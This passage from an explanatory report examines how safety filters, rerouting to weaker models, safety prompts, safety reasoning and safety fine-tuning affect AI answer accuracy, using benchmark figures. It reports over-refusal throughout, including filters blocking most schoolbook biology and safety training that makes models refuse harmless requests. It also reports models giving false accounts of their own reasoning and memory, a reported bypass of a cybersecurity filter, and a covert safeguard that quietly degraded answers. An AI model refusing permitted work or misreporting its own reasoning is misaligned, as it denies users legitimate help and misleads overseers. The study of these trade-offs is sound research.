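The computing figures are shares of the older filter's computation, not the main model's. If the older filter added about 23.7% to the main model's computation, the newest one adds less than 1% (0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%). This is a rough estimate, because the older filter in the table is not identical to the one Sharma and colleagues measured.

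False alarms are a bigger concern for users. Sharma and colleagues built an early prototype to be as hard to defeat as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It still stopped 95% of a large set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without the filter. A third version, with a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%. The false alarm rate evidently depends on the rules and the threshold as much as on the technology.

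Cunningham and colleagues contrast the newest design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in their comparison. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the probe, such as better training data or different thresholds.

These averages cover all subjects, and most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions. In the later study, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did. A user who mostly asks about science can run into a filter far more often than average.

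### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organizations. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When one of these filters fires, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic says it informs the user each time. Another safeguard, for work on developing AI models, worked differently at first, but Anthropic later changed it to hand requests to an Opus model too.

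According to Anthropic's launch announcement, rerouting occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and in the rest Fable 5's performance is "effectively the same" as Mythos 5's. This is plausible given how filters work, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that outside testers could not check it directly because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public.

Mythos 5 lifts the filters only in some areas, and both versions have had the same safety training, so comparing them also doesn't show how a model without safety checks would behave. Any false refusals the model learned in training would appear in both versions, although Anthropic reports very few of them on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

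Anthropic expected many false alarms. It deliberately sets its filters to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

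The filters can also change while the model stays the same. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic suspended both models and restored Fable 5 on July 1 with an additional classifier. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Tests run in June and July could therefore give different results even though the model's stored knowledge had not changed.

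### Biology, from a near-total block to a narrower one

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 went on sale with almost all biology questions blocked. The company reasoned that a broad filter would let everyone else use the model at once, while a precise one would delay the launch by weeks or months.

A small test from around that time shows how broad the filter was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which names no author, put 120 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. There were 15 questions from each of eight subjects:

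| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore their energy supply after intense exercise. Schoolbook biology set off the filter more often than virology, which has a much clearer link to weapons. The filter blocked none of the computer security questions, perhaps because they asked about concepts and not for working code.

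With only 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are uncertain. Even 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 80%. But the contrast between biology and mathematics is too large to be chance, and it fits Anthropic's description.

In this test, a blocked question returned an error message, and Opus 4.8 did not answer it instead. If a grader counted those errors as wrong answers, Fable 5 could have scored at most 64% overall, even if it knew every answer, and it would have scored zero on high-school biology.

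Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology filter to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the filter. In the company's testing, the August 7 update cut biology reroutings by about 85%. It was meant to let Fable 5 handle everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The Tokyo question might still have gone to Opus 5 too, because a question about sarin is close to toxicology. The user would very likely have got the right answer anyway, because the fact is so well known.

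The next version, Fable 5.1, came out on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. It also says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, found that the safeguards still refused many harmless research tasks, sometimes after the model had done much of the work. In 40% of the refusals that came partway through an analysis, the model had opened a file of raw biological data.

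Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replaced these models on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the filters are as hard to defeat as before.

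If Fable 5.1 kept the August improvements, and if the company's tests are comparable, biology requests are now rerouted about 9% as often as at launch (0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09). Most biology research still triggers the filter, as do high-risk security tasks such as penetration testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, flagged biology requests usually go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Developers who use the model through its programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves, or their users get a refusal.

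### What rerouting does to accuracy

The cost of rerouting depends on how many questions go to the weaker model and how much worse that model is. If f is the share of questions rerouted,

average accuracy = (1 − f) × strong model's accuracy + f × weak model's accuracy.

Suppose the strong model gets 80% of questions right and the weak one gets 70%. If the system reroutes 5% of the questions, the average is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 70% = 79.5%. The loss is only half a point, because it equals f times the gap between the models. Blocking the same questions costs much more:

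| Share of questions flagged | Accuracy if rerouted | Accuracy if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 79.5% | 76% |
| 50% | 75% | 40% |
| 100% | 70% | 0% |

The bottom row resembles biology at the launch of Fable 5. Nearly every question a biologist asked went to Opus 4.8, so they were in effect using the older model, and the average over all users was irrelevant to them.

The formula assumes that the flagged questions are as hard as the rest and that the gap between the models is the same on them, but neither has to be true. Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback for biology partly because it is less capable in that field, so the gap may be wide for advanced research. The gap is probably narrow for textbook facts, since both models are likely to know them.

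A similar calculation applies to hallucinations. If the strong model gives false answers to 10% of questions and the weak one to 15%, sending 5% of questions to the weak one raises the overall rate from 10% to 10.25%. A weaker model that abstains more often could lower the rate instead, and blocking an answer produces no false answer.

Anthropic's figure of 5% can't be used directly as f because it counts sessions, and a session counts even if only one of its questions is rerouted. If every session had ten questions and each question had the same independent chance of being flagged, 5% of sessions would correspond to only about 0.5% of questions. But flagged questions are likely to cluster. Suppose 5 sessions out of 100 belong to biologists who each ask 100 questions, all of them rerouted, while the other 95 sessions have five questions each. Then more than half of all questions go to the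 weaker model, although only 5% of sessions are affected. Real use probably lies well between these cases, but the session figure alone is not enough to determine where.

### Benchmark scores with and without the filters

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded rerouting in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the rerouted tasks were science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported a rate of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and said that rerouted requests still count towards the customer's bill.

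Rerouting probably had little effect on the overall index. Fable 5 scored 64.9 with rerouting, about 3.5% more than Opus 4.8. If the gap between the models was similar on the flagged tasks, sending 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8 lowered the score by less than half a point.

The filters flagged far more questions on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* page notes frequent refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second-best result of any model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th.

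The difference of 37.6 points comes entirely from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5's filters had fired, so it does not measure what Fable 5 knows. Mythos 5, which lacks some of these filters, scored 94.1%, according to figures that a Hacker News user quoted from the *System Card* for the two models. If Fable 5 was about as accurate as Mythos 5 on the questions it was allowed to answer, it answered some 59% of all the questions (55.56 ÷ 94.1), and Opus 4.8 got roughly 92% of the rest right. Rerouting would then have lowered the score by about one point, and blocking by nearly 39. The estimate is rough because it combines results from two testers and assumes that the flagged questions were no harder than the others.

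The two versions of the model perform almost equally well in coding. The same user quoted scores of 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and 80.3% and 80.0% on its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models carry out tasks by typing commands, with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5.

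Rerouting is a plausible reason for the wider gap, because Terminal-Bench 2.1 was also among the tests on which Vals AI saw the most refusals. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page, the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 85.02% with fallback models and 79.03% if every task they helped with counts as a failure. They helped with 23 of 267 tasks, and the two scores imply that about 16 of those 23 (70%) succeeded, compared with 86% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone. The fallback models may be weaker at this work, or the flagged tasks may be harder. With only 23 tasks, the difference could also be partly chance.

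Anthropic's product page directly compares the current models on one test, Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers research tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That 0.7-point gap is small compared with Fable 5.2's 22-point gain over Fable 5.1, which scored 52.6%. The filters should lower scores most in cybersecurity and protein design, but for those areas the page gives a score only for Mythos 5.2. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that with rerouting turned off, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on tests of offensive cybersecurity.

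The rerouting formula can also be used to check whether reported figures are consistent. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined 22.0%. Solving (1 − f) × 22.8 + f × 17.6 = 22.0 gives a rerouted share, f, of about 15%. But the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would have produced a combined score of 21.0%. The 15% and 35% may count different things, such as whole tasks and single refusals.

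Even professional testers found it hard to keep track of the switches. Claude Code, the Anthropic coding program some of them used, recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so anyone who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's mistakes to Fable 5.

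## Safety instructions, safety reasoning and steering while the model answers

A filter outside the model does not affect recall. Safety instructions, written reasoning about policy and direct changes to hidden states can, because they alter what the model computes on the way to an answer. Within a single forward pass, though, the computation used to check a request is not simply subtracted from what is available for recalling a fact.

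### A fixed amount of work per token

A model sends every token through all its layers, whether the question is about nerve agents or cheese. It uses each weight for roughly one multiplication and one addition. Attention adds work that grows with the length of the context, so

operations per token ≈ 2N + 4·L·n·d.

Here N is the number of weights, L the number of layers, n the number of tokens in the context and d the length of a hidden state. In a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the weights account for 16 billion operations per token. With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds about 0.5 billion. A safety instruction of 500 tokens would add another 0.26 billion, or 1.6% of the total.

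The computer does this extra work in addition to the model's usual computation, so the user waits very slightly longer. Every layer still runs in full when the model handles a safety rule, and every step that retrieves a fact still takes place. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but their designers normally fix how many.

One measurement seems to support the idea of overhead. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a test that sorts hallucinations by cause, compared the computation that four open models used when they refused and when they did not:

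| Model | Billions of operations, no refusal | Billions of operations, refusal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91.7 | 97.5 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 215.7 | 229.3 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 468.9 | 498.4 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 755.0 | 802.6 | 6.3% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model must attend to more signals and do more cross-checking to refuse. But the increase is the same in all four models, although the largest has about eight times as many weights as the smallest. Slightly longer text would produce this pattern. At two operations per weight, the figures for Llama 3.1 8B correspond to about 31 tokens with a refusal and 29 without, so two extra tokens could explain the whole difference.

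The refusals also came from tasks that test whether a model follows instructions about matters such as length, format and language, so they were not necessarily safety refusals. The comparison did not measure recall. Even if refusing takes more computation, that would not show that the model had less left for anything else.

### Safety instructions in the prompt

Attention, unlike time, is something a model has to divide. Each attention head gives every token in the context a score s, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

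share of token i = e^(s_i) ÷ (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)).

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the name "Aum Shinrikyo", and a developer then adds a page of safety rules. If the new tokens increase the denominator of the attention formula by a quarter, the name's share falls to 64% (0.80 ÷ 1.25). If the head gives the rules very low scores, the share hardly changes. Training teaches models to ignore irrelevant text to some extent, so the formula shows only that a loss of recall is possible.

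*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested safety instructions on six leading models working as agents, that is, carrying out tasks with tools such as calendars and order databases. Some of the 580 scenarios included traps, such as missing data or instructions planted by an attacker. A model succeeded only if it called the right tools in the right order and reported the results without hallucinating.

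Adding safety instructions to the system prompt barely affected the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.4 points, Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.3 and GPT-5.2 Pro lost 0.3. A difference of 0.3 points is about two scenarios and could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2, which chose the wrong tool more often than the stronger models, gained 5.5 points.

If the instructions had seriously distracted the models, their scores should have fallen. However, the benchmark measures whether agents act safely and correctly, not whether they recall facts. The agents got the details they needed, such as order numbers and delivery dates, from the tools' replies. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms tested.

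Scores were lower in scenarios with more tools. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 with one tool and 62.3 with seven. Every tool comes with its own description and rules, so adding tools is a little like adding instructions. But the model also has to choose between the tools, and scenarios with more of them are probably harder in other ways too.

In the one comparison Wu and colleagues made, adding text before factual questions did not increase hallucination. They gave Llama 3.1 8B zero, one or three worked examples before each question. On questions that test for wrong or confused knowledge, its hallucination rate was 43.9% with no examples, 43.2% with one and 43.0% with three. On questions that test for missing knowledge, the rate fell from 13.3% to 11.8%. But worked examples are meant to help, so the result may not hold for a list of prohibitions.

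A single sentence asking for caution can have a far larger effect. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 12 models 800 questions from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often require combining several facts. They told the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers gave these two models different prompts.

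With the new prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 41% of the questions in the two sets correctly. If the 80% figure covers both sets, it answered at most 20% correctly with the original instruction, so that instruction kept the model from giving at least half of the correct answers it was capable of. The new prompt also told Claude to use its whole reasoning allowance, but longer reasoning improved its accuracy by less than two points, so this explains little of the gap.

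When Ivgi and colleagues told older models to list only facts they were sure of, the models mostly hallucinated more. These newer models followed a similar instruction so strictly that they held back much of what they knew.

A long list of safety rules might act as a general request for caution and lower a model's accuracy in the same way as an instruction to abstain when unsure. None of these experiments tests this directly by putting safety rules before plain factual questions.

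### Reasoning about safety before answering

A model that writes a chain of thought can discuss whether a request is safe before it answers. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, examined how much that discussion matters. They tested four open reasoning models, each with roughly 7 to 20 billion weights, on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Four classifiers each labelled every final answer as a refusal or not.

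A simple classifier could largely predict whether the model would refuse before the model had written any visible reasoning. It read the hidden state at the first token of the chain of thought and achieved an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The first word itself predicted refusal much less well. Ri and colleagues also found that the signal in the hidden states was weak through most of the user's request and rose sharply near the end.

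They also cut chains of thought short after the first 20% and had the model write eight final answers from each one. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, then

variation = 4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 in every model, about what one would get if 19 out of 20 answers agreed. The rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

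Turning reasoning off altogether made a somewhat larger difference, but 70% to 97% of prompts still had the same usual outcome. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests when it reasoned. Three tended to comply more with both, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more.

Developers can try to make the reasoning more careful by inserting safety text into it. This table gives the share of harmless prompts that the models refused:

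| Text added to the reasoning | Qwen3-8B | Olmo 3 7B Think | Phi-4 Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 21.2% | 38.5% | 44.9% |
| Regular self-checks | 6.1% | 43.5% | 70.6% | 42.7% |
| Reminders at likely decision points | 11.0% | 44.9% | 70.4% | 49.2% |
| A short warning at the start | 13.5% | 49.1% | 71.9% | 48.8% |

The added text made some models safer. With a warning at the start, Olmo 3 complied with 30.7% of harmful requests instead of 70.6%. But it answered only 51% of the harmless requests, down from 79%. In a factual test, a drop of that size would remove about a third of the correct answers even if the model recalled every fact. The harmless requests came from tests of false refusal, so ordinary questions would probably trigger far fewer refusals.

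Safety reasoning can therefore stop a model from answering harmless questions. Ri and colleagues did not test whether it also makes the model's remaining answers vaguer or less accurate.

### Does longer reasoning make answers more factual?

Even if reasoning helps a model recall facts, a safety discussion is unlikely to help just by making the chain of thought longer. Zhao and colleagues varied how long each of the 12 models reasoned, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash became consistently more accurate with longer reasoning. On both sets of questions, o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed when it wrote ten times as much.

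Several models hallucinated more when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered incorrectly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase was 12 points for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated less with longer reasoning.

Most of these changes came from shifts in how often the models abstained. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, 95% of its new hallucinations on SimpleQA were on questions where it had previously abstained. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it abstained 93.1% of the time and answered correctly the rest of the time.

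Comparing some reasoning with none gives a more favorable result. The last column here is calculated from the other two, and GPT-5 mini's "off" setting still allows a very small amount of reasoning:

| Model on SimpleQA | Correct, reasoning off → on | False, off → on | Accuracy on attempted, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 28.6% | 29.1% → 59.3% | 30% → 33% |
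| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 27.8% | 37.5% → 46.0% | 38% → 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

GPT-5 mini gave more correct answers although it attempted fewer questions, which suggests better recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash more than doubled its correct answers, but it also attempted more than twice as many questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only slightly, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better recall and how much from more guessing. On FRAMES, all five models gave more correct answers with reasoning on.

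These results fit the WikiProfile finding that reasoning helps models recall many stored facts. WikiProfile compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly compare long reasoning with short. If reasoning helps because the model writes down a few related details, most of the benefit should come early. A paragraph about a usage policy adds tokens but few details about the subject, so there is little reason to expect it to help.

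Safety reasoning could do harm if the developer limits the length of the reasoning. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out of room before it had finished, and abstained. On FRAMES, its accuracy rose by 18 points as its average reasoning grew from 200 to 610 tokens. A tight limit is the one setting where sentences about policy could take the place of sentences that might have helped the model find the fact, although Zhao and colleagues did not test policy text. The remedy would be to raise the limit.

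### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Most safety checks are meant to leave ordinary answers as good as before, but in June 2026 Anthropic briefly used one designed to make some answers worse without telling the user.

Claude Fable 5 had a safeguard for requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, for example by building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. The model would still answer, but the system would limit its effectiveness by changing the prompt, steering the model or applying light fine-tuning. Unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, this one would not visibly switch to another model. Anthropic's launch announcement did not mention it, but the system card did. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording.

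All three methods act on the model's own computation. Changing the prompt puts different text in the context. Steering adds a direction to the hidden states, as Ferrando and colleagues did in their experiments. Light fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that software can switch on or off for each request. Each changes which tokens are likely to come next, so each could in principle cause a recall failure, a vaguer answer or a false one.

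Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It wanted the safeguard because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable protections, and because it considered recent models able to accelerate their own development. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but they would not deter the developers most willing to break them.

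Anthropic hid the safeguard mainly so that it could release it sooner. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. It could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that automated attacks try many versions of a prompt and keep those that the filter does not flag. These attacks have much less information to guide them if the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer.

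The same essay sets out the main objections. Users cannot report a false alarm that they cannot see, so Anthropic would get less of the feedback that had improved its earlier filters. The safeguard could grow in scope without anyone outside the company noticing. Much safety research involves training models, and researchers could not know whether their work would trigger the safeguard. And if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, it is unclear why Anthropic did not use them against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous.

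Other critics were harsher. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

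*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* defends Anthropic's right to stop others from using its models to build rival models, whether for safety or competitive reasons, but calls doing so secretly a serious mistake.

Anthropic changed its approach the day after the launch. It told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and the company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new filter. It revised the system card on June 11. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

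It is much less clear how the hidden safeguard affected the answers people received. The original passage gives only an expectation that the model's behavior would hardly change, except that it would be less effective at this kind of work. Anthropic published some test results, but they concern signs of distress in the model, which the company tracks in case its models have welfare. Early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress. With the launched version, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard.

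The prototypes show that changing a model while it runs can damage its reasoning well beyond what the developer intended. Neither the prototypes nor the absence of distress shows whether the launched version damaged recall.

An ordinary benchmark would not have shown whether the safeguard made answers less accurate. If the safeguard affected 0.03% of questions, a test with 1,000 questions would contain an average of 0.3 affected questions, and a test of general knowledge would probably contain none. Even if every affected answer became false, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.03 percentage points. A useful test would need many requests on the targeted subjects, with the safeguard on and off, and only Anthropic could turn it on or off.

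Individual users could hardly judge for themselves either. After the change, one commenter on the essay described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the on-screen notice.

The hidden safeguard is the clearest example of a check that could have caused the effects people suspect. But it had a narrow target and was in place only briefly, so it cannot explain vague or false answers about history, medicine or chemistry in general.

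### When a model blames its safety rules

When a user asks why an answer was vague, the model may say that its safety rules kept it from remembering. It generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text. It can draw on the hidden states from earlier in the conversation, which may hold some information about what happened. But it has also learned from a lot of writing about AI and safety rules, and can produce a plausible explanation from that alone. If an external filter cut off the answer, the model has no information about the filter unless someone adds it to the context.

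A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives a simple example, in which Claude added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

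A model's statements about its own memory can also be false. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The model abstained after brief reasoning, but after longer reasoning it wrote that it knew the 2005 list of fellows and that Mylopoulos was on it, and incorrectly answered 2005. A model's claim that a safety rule interfered with its answer could be false in the same way.

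A model's safety reasoning can be misleading even when the model writes it while deciding whether to refuse. In experiments by Ri and colleagues, between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no significant effect on what the model finally did, although a reader would have taken them for real changes in the decision.

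Claude's comments on the hidden safeguard are weak evidence for similar reasons. The essay on silent safeguards quotes Fable 5 as finding hidden degradation more uncomfortable than an open refusal. The model had first searched the web and found several articles about the policy, which the essay acknowledges probably influenced it. Anthropic also interviewed Mythos 5 about the safeguards and recorded several concerns, but only after giving the model internal documents describing the safeguards. Both models were commenting on a policy they had read about, and neither reported trouble recalling facts.

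Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests that the researchers check its self-reports against evidence from its internal states. Such checks are sensible because hidden states can contain information that a model's answers do not reflect, as Nguyen and colleagues found with their small classifier.

A model's explanation can still suggest what to test. If the explanation attributes a missing fact to a particular instruction, a developer can ask the question in new conversations with and without that instruction, enough times to rule out chance. If the fact appears reliably only without the instruction, the instruction was preventing the model from giving it. Finding out whether the model failed to recall the fact or recalled it but left it out would take a further test, such as a multiple-choice question with the instruction back in place.

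## Safety and security training that changes the model's weights

Unlike a safety instruction or steering, training changes the weights that the model uses for every question.

### How training on refusals changes other answers

In the simplest kind of safety training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the weights until the model is likely to produce those refusals. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns to imitate example answers. Each adjustment can also change the answers to other questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe this side effect with a standard approximation for small steps:

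change in error on another task ≈ −η × (g_safety · g_other).

Here η is the step size. Each g is a gradient, a list showing how much the error on a task would rise if each weight increased slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. If the sum is positive, similar weight changes reduce the error on both tasks, so safety training also makes the model better at the other task. If the sum is negative, safety training makes the model worse at the other task.

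The most direct side effect is false refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to harmless wording in harmful training requests. One such request is for help creating a fake testimonial video. Only the deception makes it harmful, but the model also learns to associate "Can you help me" and "create a video" with refusal. It may then refuse harmless requests with similar wording.

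To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71.4% after. When GPT-4o reworded the requests to resemble the originals less and less, the refusal rate fell to 45.4%.

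Developers usually try to prevent false refusals by adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. When Xue and colleagues added about 22,000 general examples, the model still refused 95.75% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. When they added 248 harmless examples built from the wording of the harmful ones, it refused only 0.99%. The model trained on these 248 examples was somewhat less safe, complying with 8% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 1.4% for the model trained on general examples.

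A model is more likely to wrongly refuse the question about the Tokyo subway than a mathematics problem, because harmful training requests about chemical attacks probably share some words with the subway question.

Very little training is enough to produce this behavior. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a reasoning model with 7 billion weights on just ten safety examples. Its average safety score rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the source dataset. But on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, the share it answered fell from 100% to between 30% and 52%. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates something the model has already learned, since ten examples could hardly teach it what is harmful.

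### The safety tax on reasoning

Xie and colleagues credit Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the safety tax, also known as the "alignment tax". Sun, Zhang and colleagues explain that when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, it mixed general text into the later training to help the model retain what it had learned before. This remedy is still common. It reduces the losses, but it takes more computing and the developer has to find the right mixture.

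Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much safety training harms models that write a long chain of thought. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion weights. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples and compared two datasets. In SafeChain, each refusal follows a long discussion of the request. In DirectRefusal, which they created, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!"

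| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training to reason | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After training to reason | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal training almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more accuracy than it had gained from learning to reason. Two other models with 32 billion weights each lost about 15 points on GPQA after the same training. After SafeChain training, one lost 8 points and the other only 1.

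AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA combines scientific knowledge with reasoning, so these losses provide little evidence about recall. However, Calderon and colleagues found that a chain of thought helps models recall many stored facts. If training on one-sentence chains of thought teaches a model to reason less in general, the model could recall fewer facts, even if it still stores all of them.

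Huang and colleagues give one example that fits this, in which they asked a model for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. Before safety training, the model reasoned at length and named a vulgar verb beginning with the same letter. After training on SafeChain, it answered that Spanish has no direct equivalent with that letter, although it mentioned a form of the same verb in passing. After training on DirectRefusal, it refused. The SafeChain answer looks like a recall failure followed by a false statement, but it is a single answer, and a model can answer differently on another try.

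### Whether the tax is inherent

Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this way of training, but research from 2026 suggests that much of it comes from unsuitable training data.

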